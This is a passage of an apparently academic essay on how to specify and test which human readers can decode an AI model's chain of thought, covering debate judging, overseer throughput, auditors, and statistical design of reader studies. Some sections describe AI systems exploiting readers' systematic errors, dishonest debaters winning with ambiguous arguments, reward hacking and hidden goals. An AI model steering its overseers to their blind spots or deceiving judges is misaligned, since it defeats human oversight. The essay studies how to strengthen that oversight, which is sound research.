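E₁ − E₂ = (L₁ − L₂) + (g₁ − g₂).

If lay readers do better with the first display than with the second, experts will too, unless expertise helps so much more with the second that it cancels the first display's advantage.

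L₁ − L₂ was probably about ten percentage points for the photographs and synthetic pictures, and expertise seemed to add little with either, so the lay ranking held for experts. The ranking reverses for the robot's two displays. A lay reader names the plan 50% of the time with the plain summary and 25% of the time with the formal notation, a 25-point lead for the summary. Expertise adds nothing to the summary's rate and 75 points to the notation's, so the notation leads by 50 points for an expert.

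Calculating g₁ and g₂ requires testing experts, but we can often predict which will be larger from the knowledge each display requires. If neither display requires knowledge that experts have and lay readers lack, both gains should be close to zero. If only one display requires technical knowledge, lay readers are likely to underrate that display.

The same question can be asked of each task.

| What the reader has to do | Expertise it calls for | Lay results as a guide to experts |
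|---|---|---|
| Match images by their appearance | None | Good |
| Notice a plan stated in plain words | Little | Probably good |
| Judge whether a technical step is right | Subject | Poor, and likely to be too low |
| Read an unfamiliar code at first sight | Notation | Reasonable for subject experts without practice, poor for code-trained readers |
| Say what influenced the model | System | Reasonable for subject experts, unknown for people who have studied the model |
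| Rate how clear or accurate a text seems | Depends on the text | Poor, and likely to be too high |

Every row except the last applies only when the experimenters know the right answers and score readers against them. The table shows how often readers are right, not how much the text helps them, which also depends on what they could have worked out without it. In the X-ray study, the group with less expertise may have gained more from the marks because it had more room to improve.

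For machine reasoning, most of these judgements are predictions. Levy, Bhambri and Lim and their colleagues all tested people on chains of thought or worked solutions, but none compared lay readers with subject specialists on material that required specialist knowledge. They also didn't compare people who had studied a particular model with people who hadn't.

The participants of Levy and colleagues come closest, because some had a scientific or technical background, but they did as badly as the others. This is what we would expect from the table, since knowing more science does not help anyone tell which sentence influenced a model's arithmetic. Researchers who had spent months experimenting on DeepSeek-R1 might still do better, and chemists might do better than lay readers at finding a dangerous step in a chain of thought about chemistry.

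A direct test would give half of a group of chemists and half of a group of non-chemists ten hours of practice reading one model's reasoning about chemistry. All of them would then read new transcripts and say what the model intended to make and whether its method would work. If identifying the intended product depends on practice and judging the method depends on knowledge of chemistry, trained lay readers could replace chemists for the first task but not the second.

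## Which readers an alignment guarantee needs

Suppose trained lay readers can tell what a model intends to make, but only chemists can tell whether its method would work. If the developer announces that "people can read the model's reasoning", it has promised very little, because nobody knows which people it means or what they can find out. A *decodability guarantee* is specific enough to test. With its blanks visible, it looks like this:

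An alignment guarantee needs to specify who the readers are, how much time, which tools and how much practice they have, which facts about the system's private state they will recover, in which cases, and with what minimum probability.

A developer might fill it in as follows: "In transcripts of synthesis tasks, chemistry graduates with ten minutes per transcript, a search engine and 40 hours of practice on this model will have at least a 0.9 probability of recognising a plan to make a banned chemical." This claim is worth making because it could easily turn out to be false. A developer who leaves a blank can fill it in after seeing the results, for example by deciding that "readers" meant the graduates who did best.

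The guarantee also needs a limit on false alarms, since a reader who objected to every transcript would catch every plan. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for separate limits on misses and false alarms, because it can hide a high miss rate. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied language models judging other models' answers. In 14 of 20 settings, at least 70% of the judge's errors were endorsements of wrong answers. In one set of 120 debates, the judge was wrong only 8.3% of the time, but every error was such an endorsement. If one answer in ten had been wrong, that judge would have missed five out of six wrong answers.

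### Every reader, one reader or the average

If three readers independently recognise a dangerous plan 90%, 50% and 10% of the time, how reliably they recognise it as a group depends on how the guarantee is worded.

| Claim | What has to reach the stated probability | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Every user can | The weakest user's chance | 10% |
| The appointed overseer can | The chance of whoever holds the post | 90%, 50% or 10% |
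| At least one auditor will | The chance that they don't all miss it | 95.5% |
| The average reader can | The mean of their chances | 50% |

The 95.5% is 1 − (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9). It is useful only if somebody acts when one auditor objects and the other two see nothing wrong. A customer who happens to be the third reader cannot rely on the 50%. "Every user can" is the most demanding of the four claims, but it does not mean that all three readers will catch the same plan, which happens only 4.5% of the time.

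Averaging over cases causes the same problem as averaging over readers. A reader who catches 90% of plans may catch every plan of nine kinds and none of the tenth. Whether this matters depends on how much harm one missed plan can do. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, distinguish low-stakes alignment, where a few bad actions can't cause egregious harm by themselves, from high-stakes alignment, where they can. An average is a reasonable guarantee in low-stakes settings, but in high-stakes ones, a reader who misses only one plan in a hundred may still miss one that causes egregious harm.

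An average is weaker still if the system has an incentive to find the reader's blind spots. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) studies methods that break a hard question into a tree of smaller ones and ask a person only about those that aren't broken down further. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* identifies systematic human error as a weak point of this approach. A person who is wrong about 1% of the small questions will seldom be asked one of those if the questions are chosen at random, but a system that can identify them can try to steer her to one every time.

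### Ten readers

Adding readers can greatly increase the share of problems caught if the readers miss problems independently. If each reader catches 30% of problems, the probability that ten independent readers all miss a given problem is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so together they catch about 97%.

That calculation assumes that every problem is equally hard. Suppose instead that 40% of problems are unreadable to everyone and that each reader catches the rest half the time. The average reader still catches 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%, but ten readers together catch 0.6 × (1 − 0.5¹⁰), which is just under 60%, and hiring a hundred more would make no noticeable difference.

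| Readers | All problems equally hard | 40% unreadable to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 45% |
| 3 | 66% | 53% |
| 5 | 83% | 58% |
| 10 | 97% | 60% |

If q is the chance that a reader catches a particular problem, k readers catch a share 1 − E[(1 − q)ᵏ] of the problems, where E averages over problems. Because (1 − q)ᵏ is a convex function of q, assuming that every problem has the average q gives a share that is either exact or too high.

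A study that gives each transcript to one reader would report 30% in both columns. Giving each transcript to two readers would help tell the columns apart, since both would catch the same problem 9% of the time in the left-hand column and 15% of the time in the right-hand one. But two readers wouldn't be enough to distinguish a problem that no reader can catch from one that a reader catches 2% of the time. A hundred readers would catch most problems of the second kind.

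Some problems will probably be of the unreadable sort. The text may not contain the relevant information, or it may lead every reader to the same mistake, as some of the arithmetic questions set by Levy and colleagues probably did. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that if safety research is left to AI agents, it may rest on arguments that no human can follow, so nobody could find the errors. It also warns that agents with shared weights and training data produce correlated work. Ten readers who took the same course from the same teacher may have a milder form of that problem.

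Adding readers also increases false alarms. Suppose all problems are equally hard and each of the ten readers, again independently, objects to 5% of harmless transcripts.

| Stop the system if | Problems caught | Harmless transcripts stopped |
|---|---|---|
| At least one reader objects | 97% | 40% |
| At least two object | 85% | 9% |
| A majority (six) object | 5% | Almost none |

A majority vote is therefore much worse than a single reader at catching problems that most readers miss. Requiring two objections before stopping a task seems a fair compromise here, although the right rule depends on how bad it is to stop a harmless one.

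### How good a judge has to be

All this takes the quality of each reader as given. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) asked whether people are good enough readers for a safety method called debate to work. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. The judge doesn't have to be able to find the answer herself. In one of their examples, someone is choosing between Alaska and Bali for a holiday. One debater objects that her passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the other replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. She can follow both points even if she wouldn't have thought of them herself.

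The debaters train to win, so they adapt to the judge. If she corrects her biases once somebody points them out, honest arguments should win and debate improves her judgement. If she welcomes whatever supports her biases, the debaters learn to exploit them. Irving and Askell therefore suspect, though they call this "only intuition", that debate works for judges above some threshold of ability and fails for those below it. The region between failure and success could be very wide, or the threshold could vary so much between questions that even strong judges are often below it. Irving and Askell also didn't know whether people are above or below the threshold.

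They list seven questions for experiments: how well people judge without training, whether researchers can tell good judges from bad ones (ideally without knowing the right answers), whether skill in one subject carries over to another, whether training helps, which questions people judge well, which rules make debates easier to judge, and whether groups judge better than individuals. Their model is the research on superforecasters, amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals and stayed accurate for years. They hope to find or train "superjudges" in the same way, but warn that knowing a subject may be quite different from judging arguments well.

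Their own trials were informal. In a debate about theoretical computer science, a layperson who was present throughout misunderstood the question and so chose the liar. In another debate, the judge could ask questions, and everyone who judged it chose the honest debater. Two debates can't establish much, but they suggest that a reader specification should record whether the reader can ask for clarification.

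Later experiments with people have had mixed results. UK AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* describes studies at OpenAI in which dishonest debaters could win with ambiguous language, or with long arguments whose flaws were hard to find. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, cites mostly negative findings from debates about code judged by people with no coding experience. It says human experiments are still needed to settle whether people are above the threshold.

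The largest recent test is Carro, Mester and colleagues' *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). They recruited 507 non-experts online and asked about little-known scientific and technological developments. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, and about half began with a mistaken general belief about the topic. In the main condition, participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again, and accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one answer and participants could question it, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

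That is a real improvement, but accuracy started below chance. The percentages imply about 92 judges in the main condition, and 57.6% of 92 is only 1.5 standard errors above chance. Another group of roughly 127 people read debates before discussing them, and 63% chose correctly after reading, which makes it more likely that people judge better than chance after a debate. Both figures are far too low for a guarantee.

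The experiment partly answers two more of Irving and Askell's questions. One is how to recognise a good judgement without knowing the right answer. Judgements made with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% overall. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy only to 75% and left just 28% of the judgements. The other question is whether groups help. Discussion made no difference, but votes weighted by confidence were right 65% of the time. This is roughly the gain expected from combining votes, since a simple majority of three independent judges who are each right 61% of the time would be right 66% of the time.

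The experiment can't show whether superjudges exist, because each participant judged only one debate. Someone who was right may have been skilful or lucky. For the same reason, it can't show whether good judges stay good when the subject changes.

Results for machine judges don't fit a simple threshold either. Carro and colleagues found that the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72% to 48% after it read debates, as expected of a judge below the threshold. But Claude Sonnet 4, a much stronger model, also seemed to get worse (85% to 79%, p = 0.068), while GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. People started lower than all three models and improved. Part of the explanation may be that the models already knew most of the answers, so reading a debate could do little except lead them to change correct answers to wrong ones.

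Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, varied the judge's strength while training the debaters. With a weakened judge, a debate of one answer and one reply was much less robust than with the standard judge. Adding a rebuttal nearly restored the accuracy the standard judge achieved without one. A better procedure can therefore make up for some of a reader's weakness, at least when the reader is a language model. The experiment tested only two judge strengths, so it could not show whether performance declines gradually or collapses at some point as the judge gets weaker.

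Evidence from machine judges suggests that a larger panel is not necessarily more reliable. Irving and Askell note that majority voting can make weakly good judgements strong but weakly bad ones worse. Carro and colleagues found that panels of seven copies of one model did no better than panels of three, and that when most of a panel shared a false belief, the vote usually preserved it. Discussion improved accuracy only in panels of seven that mixed different models, from 58% to 64%. Those panels also had different instructions about who the judges were, so the mixture of models may not have been the cause.

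### Two readers defined by law

United States patent law specifies which reader a text must satisfy. An inventor must describe the invention well enough "to enable any person skilled in the art" to make and use it. According to Goodwin's *Supreme Court Affirms Amgen Patents’ Invalidity in Closely Watched Enablement Case* (2023), the court that hears patent appeals takes this to mean that a skilled person must be able to make and use the full scope of the invention without "undue experimentation".

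Courts decide how much experimentation is undue by weighing the eight *Wands* factors, which Sterne Kessler's *Amgen Inc. v. Sanofi* (2024) lists. Several correspond to things a decodability guarantee must specify. The skill of people in the field corresponds to the reader's expertise, the amount of experimentation roughly to her time, and the breadth of the claims to the range of facts she must recover. Others concern what the text gives her, such as guidance and working examples, or how predictable the field is. There is no fixed number of hours, and Thompson Coburn's *USPTO says Wands is still the test post-Amgen* reports that what counts as reasonable depends on the invention and the field.

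In *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023), Amgen had claimed every antibody that bound to particular places on an enzyme, whatever the antibody's structure. The Supreme Court unanimously agreed with the lower court that the patents didn't enable everything Amgen claimed. The Court did not mention the *Wands* factors, but the patent office's guidance to its examiners (USPTO, 2024) keeps them in use.

Patent law's requirement of full scope is worth borrowing. A developer whose readers recognise 20 kinds of planted misbehaviour should not claim that they can recognise other kinds without a reason to think those are similar. Patent law also puts the burden on the writer, who can lose the patent if the description is inadequate. But the skilled person is imaginary. Judges hear evidence about what she could have done, and no one has to test the text on real readers and count how many succeed. She may also be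 allowed months of laboratory work, so the standard does not suit someone who has to stop an AI agent within hours.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that real people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, avoid trusting it too readily, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

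For systems that identify people from biometric data, Article 14 also generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. This guards against false matches but does not help to find missed ones. If two independent readers would each confirm 10% of false matches and 90% of true ones, both would confirm 1% of the false matches and 81% of the true ones.

Neither article applies yet. A regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the relevant part of the Act, chapter III, sections 1 to 3 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. A more general duty to support staff in understanding AI already applies.

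Unlike patent law, the Act requires an overseer with the authority to act on what she reads, a requirement that is easy to overlook when designing an experiment. But it sets no minimum score for her. An employer could train an overseer carefully and still not know whether she catches 90% of errors or 10%. The technical standards now in preparation could require such a measurement. The Act also requires overseers to interpret a system's *output* correctly, which may not involve recovering its private state.

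### Four candidates

The user who set the task is the most natural choice of reader. She knows what she asked for, so she may notice that the system is solving a different problem even if a stranger would not. She is also already present, has a reason to care about the result, and does not have to trust a third party to read for her.

However, many users lack the knowledge to check the work, which may be why they asked for help. Some would welcome a harmful plan because they intend the harm. The person harmed may also be someone other than the user. In the attack on Hugging Face, the victim had not set the task and could not see the agents' reasoning. A guarantee for users is therefore best suited to mistakes that mainly affect the user, and it protects outsiders poorly.

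A trained overseer doesn't have to be the person the system is trying to please. Her employer can test her, retrain her when the model changes and give her the power to stop it. The chief objection is that she can't keep up. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, include limited attention and throughput among five bottlenecks in human supervision. At one minute per transcript, reading a million transcripts a day would take more than 2,000 people working eight-hour days. If one transcript in 10,000 contains a problem, each person would see one about every 21 working days. UK AISI notes that sustained attention is difficult when nearly everything is fine, and an overseer's score in an experiment where half of the transcripts are bad could greatly overstate how well she would do that job.

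The overseer usually works for the company that profits from keeping the system running, so she may not report every plan she recognises. If she recognises 90% of plans but reports only half of those, a decodability test would record 90% even though only 45% of plans are reported.

Specialist auditors can have advantages that most readers lack: knowledge of the subject, practice reading the model's writing, weeks to work, and permission to run the model. Only one of them has to find the problem. This makes them the best choice for finding a hidden goal that may not affect the system's behaviour for months. They are expensive, though, and their work may come after the damage, as the investigation of the Hugging Face attack did.

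Auditors usually need the developer's consent to get access, and everyone else has to trust what they report. If all of the auditors come from a few organisations, share the same methods and hope to be invited back, having many of them is little evidence that they are independent. A developer could reduce the reliance on these auditors by letting a group it did not choose read the same material. Even then, some transcripts may contain information that auditors are not allowed to see. UK AISI suggests redacting or paraphrasing such passages, but this could remove the evidence, so somebody with full access would have to check whether it had.

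The general public is the hardest reader to satisfy, but also the hardest to co-opt. If anyone could read a system's reasoning, people would not have to trust the developer, the overseer or the auditors. Some members of the public also have unusual knowledge and may notice problems that every auditor missed. But giving everyone access would mean publishing users' private information, trade secrets and, in some cases, instructions for making weapons. Most people would never look, and those who did might lack the technical knowledge to see what was wrong. A guarantee that *every* member of the public can decode the reasoning is probably impossible to keep for any system that does advanced chemistry.

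An AI system that acts on the world without waiting for a user probably needs at least two guarantees, one concerning an overseer who can stop it in time and one concerning auditors who look for what the overseer would miss. The public should be able to see how well the overseer and auditors did and who chose them, but it doesn't have to be able to read every transcript.

### Writing for the least prepared reader

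For many tasks, such as planning a holiday, a system could avoid choosing a particular reader by writing plainly enough for everyone to understand. With harder material, writing that plainly has a drawback.

One drawback of rewriting reasoning for lay readers is that it gets longer. If a chemist can follow 1,000 words of reasoning but a lay reader needs 4,000 words with every term explained, the longer version takes the chemist 16 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, instead of four. In an eight-hour day she can read 30 transcripts instead of 120. The explanations might also distract her, as they seem to distract experienced learners. If a developer rewrites everything for lay readers, its best readers may therefore find fewer problems.

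Precision can also be lost. If the robot could show only its plain summary, an expert could no longer learn exactly which plan it had. A model can become less capable too, as happened when Kirchner and colleagues trained one to satisfy a weak verifier. And if training rewards whatever convinces an unprepared reader, the system may adapt to her mistakes, as happened with hurried readers.

The system could avoid some of this by keeping its technical reasoning for specialists and adding a plain account for users. But the user's guarantee would then depend on the two versions agreeing, which she can't check herself. Auditors could compare a random sample of the paired versions.

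## Sampling readers and reporting the result

A developer who guarantees that chemistry graduates will recognise a dangerous plan 90% of the time is making a claim about thousands of people, but has probably tested fewer than 50. The graduates tested are a sample of readers, just as the test transcripts are a sample of what the model writes. Researchers usually allow for the chance that the score would differ with other transcripts, but they often forget that it might also differ with other readers.

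Psychologists used to make the opposite mistake. Suppose 40 people read ten nouns faster than ten verbs. Testing another 400 people would make the result more certain for those 20 words, but not for other nouns and verbs, because a few of the ten nouns may just be unusually easy. The psychologist Herbert H. Clark named this mistake in the title of a 1973 paper, *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. Statisticians treat words as *fixed* if the conclusion is only about those words, and as *random* if they stand for a larger population.

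The fallacy can produce many false positives, where a test finds an effect that isn't there. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, used simulations to measure how often this happens with various tests. In extreme cases, tests that allowed for chance only in the choice of people, or only in the choice of items, gave false positives at least ten times as often as intended, which is at least half the time if the intended rate is 5%.

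One reply to Clark, summarised in Schuurman's (2011) lecture slides, is that researchers don't always pick their words at random. If they match the words in the two conditions, or use every word in both, differences between words cause much less bias. Similarly, if every reader is tested both with and without the chain of thought, it can't look useful just because cleverer readers were given it. But some readers may benefit from it more than others, and a small study could happen to include the ones who benefit most.

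Whether an analysis treats readers as fixed or as a sample can change its result. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) re-examined their own comparison of eight language models that had summarised sentences as emojis. Three fluent Bangla speakers had rated how well the emojis captured the emotion of 290 sentences. Using the usual analysis, which treats the raters as fixed, Sadab and Sakhawat found statistically significant differences in 19 of the 28 pairs of models, but they found none when they treated the raters as a sample. One model came first when they left out one rater and last when they left out another.

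They calculate that a reliable ranking would require 27 raters, and that no number of extra sentences would make up for having only three raters. Even 27 is probably too low, because the calculation assumes that the differences between the models' average scores are real. The raters disagreed so much about the models that we would expect chance alone to produce bigger differences than those observed.

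### Reader studies in radiology

Radiologists have the same problem when they compare two kinds of scan, because they differ in skill and in how much a new technique helps them. They handle it with a *multi-reader multi-case study*, in which several readers interpret a shared set of cases under each condition. The analysis usually treats both readers and cases as random.

Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, use the example of five radiologists who looked for tears in the aorta on two kinds of MRI scan. Each radiologist's score is the chance that they rate a patient with a tear higher than a patient without one, with ties counting as half. The average scores for the two kinds of scan were 0.941 and 0.897. Hillis and Schartz calculate that, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05, a new study would need 134 patients with eight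 readers or 213 with five. With three readers, even 2,000 patients would not be enough. If the conclusion only has to hold for the five readers in the study, 126 patients would be enough.

A study that draws conclusions about readers in general should use at least four readers, and preferably more. A study with fewer should treat its readers as fixed and state that its conclusion applies only to them. If different people read each kind of scan, a study with about 135 patients needs 20 readers instead of eight, because differences in the readers' general ability no longer cancel out.

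The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends multi-reader multi-case studies for software that marks possible abnormalities on scans. Its guidance, *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), is not binding, but it is much more specific about readers than most research on machine reasoning. FDA advises manufacturers to choose readers who represent the clinicians who will use the software, and to report the readers' qualifications and experience. It warns that a few readers with similar training, such as colleagues at one clinic, may not represent other clinicians. It sets no minimum number of readers, but advises manufacturers to justify their number on both statistical and clinical grounds. It also recommends confidence intervals that reflect differences between readers as well as between cases.

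Before the test, readers should learn to use the software and the rating scale, and practise on cases that are not in the test. If they will see the same case with and without the software, FDA recommends at least four weeks between sessions so that they don't remember it. The clinicians who establish the right answers should not also be readers.

Most of this applies to chains of thought with little change. The main gap is that a decodability study also needs to measure how much readers improve with practice. Radiologists already know how to read scans, and the recommended training only prepares them for the study.

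### Why more items cannot replace readers

Suppose R readers each answer questions about the same I items, and the score is their average accuracy. The variance of that score is

σ²_R/R + σ²_I/I + σ²_e/(RI).

σ_R is the standard deviation of readers' true accuracy, meaning what each would score on an unlimited supply of items. σ_I is the standard deviation of the items' difficulty, measured as the share of all readers who would get each item right. σ_e covers everything specific to one reader's answer to one item, such as a lucky guess, a lapse of attention or a topic she happens to know. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the score.

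For example, take standard deviations of 0.10 for readers, 0.20 for items and 0.40 for the remainder. (These fit readers who average 70% on right-or-wrong questions, because the three variances add up to 0.21, which is 0.7 × 0.3.) With five readers and 200 items, the variance is

0.01/5 + 0.04/200 + 0.16/1,000 = 0.00236,

so the standard error is about 0.049. If the readers score 70%, the interval runs from about 60% to 80%.

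Doubling the items to 400 reduces the standard error only to 0.047, whereas doubling the readers to ten reduces it to 0.036. With five readers, the standard error can't fall below 0.045 however many items they read, because the first term doesn't depend on the number of items. Leaving that term out gives a standard error of 0.019 and an interval from 66% to 74%, which is right for a claim about those five people but misleading for a claim about readers like them.

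Spreading a fixed number of readings over more people usually lowers the standard error, and giving each person different items lowers it more. These are the standard errors for 1,000 readings.

| Readers | Items per reader | Everyone reads the same items | Everyone reads different items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.039 | 0.035 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.038 | 0.026 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.049 | 0.020 |

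If everyone reads the same items, 50 readers do no better than five, because there are too few items. Giving readers different items avoids this, but it requires far more items and hides whether readers all fail on the same ones. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a result that, under particular assumptions and with a large enough budget, labelling new items can be better than relabelling old ones. This is compatible with the table, since an experimenter can add both readers and items and still have few people read each item.

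Studies may need more readers than experimenters expect. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), the best number of raters for one dataset rose from 40 to 100 when the analysis tracked how each rater behaved across items.

Decodability is a difference between two scores, which changes what σ_R and σ_I measure in the formula. If the same people read with and without the representation, their general ability cancels out, and σ_R becomes the standard deviation of their *gains* from the representation. Similarly, if every item appears in both conditions, σ_I becomes the standard deviation of the items' gains.

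### A model study

Suppose a model plans chemical syntheses, and experimenters want to know how well people can tell from its chain of thought which of four products it intends to make. They collect 160 transcripts in which they know the answer because they assigned the goal in instructions that readers will not see. (A model might write more openly about an assigned goal than about one it acquired in training, so a good score would not automatically carry over to hidden goals.)

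Readers always see the user's request and what the model has done so far. In half of the questions, they also see the chain of thought. They know the four products are equally common, and they give a probability for each, so the experimenters can report the result in bits as well as accuracy.

| Group of 16 readers | Knowledge of chemistry | Practice before the study |
|---|---|---|
| Lay readers | None beyond school | None |
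| Domain experts | A degree in chemistry | None |
| Code-trained readers | None beyond school | 100 hours on this model's text, with feedback |

Each reader answers questions on 80 transcripts, ten in each of eight conditions. The conditions vary whether the reader sees the chain of thought, has two or ten minutes per transcript, and can use a search engine. A reader who uses all the time allowed will take eight hours, which is best spread over several days.

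All three groups then practise for 20 hours on other transcripts and see the right answer after each one. They take a short test without feedback after five hours and again after ten. Finally, they answer questions on the 80 transcripts they have not yet seen, in the same eight conditions. Half of each group starts with one set of 80 transcripts and half with the other, so a difference in difficulty between the sets can't be mistaken for learning. The conditions rotate between readers so that each transcript appears in all eight. No reader sees a transcript twice, which also avoids the four-week wait.

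The condition without the chain of thought is just as important after readers have practiced. They may learn that the model usually orders a certain solvent when it intends to make a certain product, and their accuracy would then improve even when they don't read its reasoning. Subtracting their accuracy without the chain of thought removes that improvement from the score.

To estimate the precision of the first test, suppose readers' gains have a standard deviation of 0.10, transcripts' gains 0.20 and the remainder 0.40. For one group, averaged over time limits and tools, the standard error of the gain is

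√(0.01/16 + 0.04/160 + 4 × 0.16/1,280) ≈ 0.037.

The factor of 4 arises because the gain compares two halves of the group's 1,280 answers. A gain of 20 percentage points would therefore have an interval from about 13 to 27 points. The difference in gain between two groups has a standard error of about 5 points, so the study could detect a 15-point difference but would often miss a 5-point difference.

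The standard deviations are guesses, and a pilot with a few readers would improve them. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) shows how to plan a study from such estimates by simulating many studies with different numbers of raters and items and counting how often they detect an effect of a given size. In those simulations, raters and items can differ both in their overall scores and in how much they favour one system over another.

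### What to drop if money is short

Readers' pay for the model study would be roughly $129,000 at $100 an hour for chemists and $25 for everyone else, including the code-trained group's first 100 hours. These rates are assumptions, but they show which comparisons are expensive.

The first cut should be the code-trained group, which would save about $55,000. Lay readers with 20 hours of practice can partly replace it, though they can't show what much longer practice would achieve. The next candidate is the ten-minute limit, which takes up five sixths of the testing time. Asking all the questions with a two-minute limit instead would save about another $21,000. But if the real overseer will have ten minutes, the experimenters should keep the ten-minute limit and drop the shorter one, even though that saves much less.

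Comparing readers with and without a search engine takes almost no extra work, because it reuses the same questions. Dropping the comparison saves no hours, but it doubles the number of answers in each remaining condition. Without the comparison, all readers should have whatever tools they would have at work.

The last things to drop from a study are the condition without the chain of thought, the comparison between lay readers and chemists, and the readers' practice. Without practice, a low score would show only that people can't read the text at first sight, as in the early tests of spectrograms.

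### What to report

Developers rarely report this kind of detail consistently, even for simpler tests. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological abilities. Citing a 2025 paper by Wei and colleagues, they complain that developers may claim a model scores above the human average without defining how expert those humans were. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports with the standard and found that many recommended details appeared inconsistently and a few were missing from all three.

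When a test includes a human baseline, McCaslin and colleagues want developers to describe the participants and how they recruited them, report performance statistics, and explain how they got participants to perform well. A decodability study should report all of this and more, because it measures the readers themselves.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Population | Whom the readers represent, and whether the analysis treats them as random or fixed |
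| Recruitment | Where they came from, how many applied, and who dropped out and when |
| Expertise | Knowledge of the subject and of the system, separately |
| Training exposure | Hours, number of items, type of feedback, the teacher if any, and previous use of language models |
| Tools and time | What readers could use, the time limit, and the time they took |
| Incentives | Pay, bonuses, and the effort the experimenters asked for |
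| Items | Their number and source, how common each answer was, and how the experimenters knew the right answers |
| Scores | Accuracy with and without the representation, separately for each group and condition, with misses and false alarms where they apply |
| Uncertainty | Intervals that allow for both readers and items |
| Spread | The estimated standard deviation between readers, and every reader's own score |
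| Learning curve | Gain at each amount of practice, for the group and for each reader |
| Plan | The main comparisons, and the result that would count as failure, fixed before the test |

Luck makes the spread between readers look wider than it is. If 16 people with identical skill each answered 40 questions and averaged 70%, their scores would typically range from about 57% to 83%. The experimenters therefore have to subtract the variance due to luck. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.12 and luck alone would produce 0.07, the standard deviation of the readers' skill is about 0.10, since variances add and 0.12² − 0.07² ≈ 0.10². Luck also probably raised the best reader's score, so a developer who picks her should test her again on new items before quoting it.

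Individual learning curves are worth publishing because an average can hide how people learn. Suppose each reader's score jumps from 25% to 85% when they notice the crucial clue, but readers notice it at different times. The average rises smoothly even though no individual score did. If a few readers never notice the clue, the average also levels off below 85%, and someone who saw only the average might conclude that the code is partly unreadable for everyone. Readers who gave up also belong in the report, because otherwise the curve describes only the people who persisted for 20 hours.

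Some transcripts will be too dangerous to publish, especially in chemistry. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving sensitive details like these to an independent third party and including its statement in the report. That would work for the transcripts, but the description of the readers is seldom dangerous, so there is little reason to withhold it.

### When experts are scarce

A leading AI developer could easily afford expert readers, though they would be expensive for a university group. Sixteen chemists for 37 hours each would cost about $59,000 at the assumed rate, much less than the roughly $400,000 in model credits spent investigating the attack on Hugging Face. Busy specialists also take part in studies like these. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* describes a study in Singapore with 500 cases and 17 readers (four consultants, four senior radiologists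 and nine residents).

More money can't solve the problem if there are hardly any experts, but a small population is also easier to sample. If N people in the world have the relevant expertise and R of them, chosen at random, take part, the first term of the variance becomes (σ²_R/R)(1 − R/N). With five of 20 experts, the standard error in the earlier example falls from 0.049 to 0.043. If all five of a company's auditors take part and the guarantee covers only them, the reader term disappears and 0.019 is the correct standard error until one of them is replaced.

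Experimenters can also reduce the number of cases each expert reads. Hillis and Schartz describe designs in which each reader, or each small group of readers, gets a different set of cases. These designs need fewer cases per reader for the same statistical power, but more cases in total. Having two or three experts read each set lets experimenters check whether they miss the same things.

A few experts can't provide a good estimate of how much experts differ. Suppose the estimated standard deviation from four experts is 0.10. If experts' true scores are normally distributed and measured without random error, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.06 to 0.37. With 16 experts and the same estimate, it would run from 0.07 to 0.15. Four experts may therefore be enough to show that chemists can read a text, but too few to establish that nearly every chemist can.

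Replacing experts with a program is cheaper still. Sadab and Sakhawat suggest scoring emojis by how well a small classifier learns to predict a sentence's emotion from them. The scores barely change when they retrain the classifier with different random seeds, but this consistency doesn't show that a person could read the emojis. A developer who uses such a program should name it as the reader and test at least a few people on the same items.
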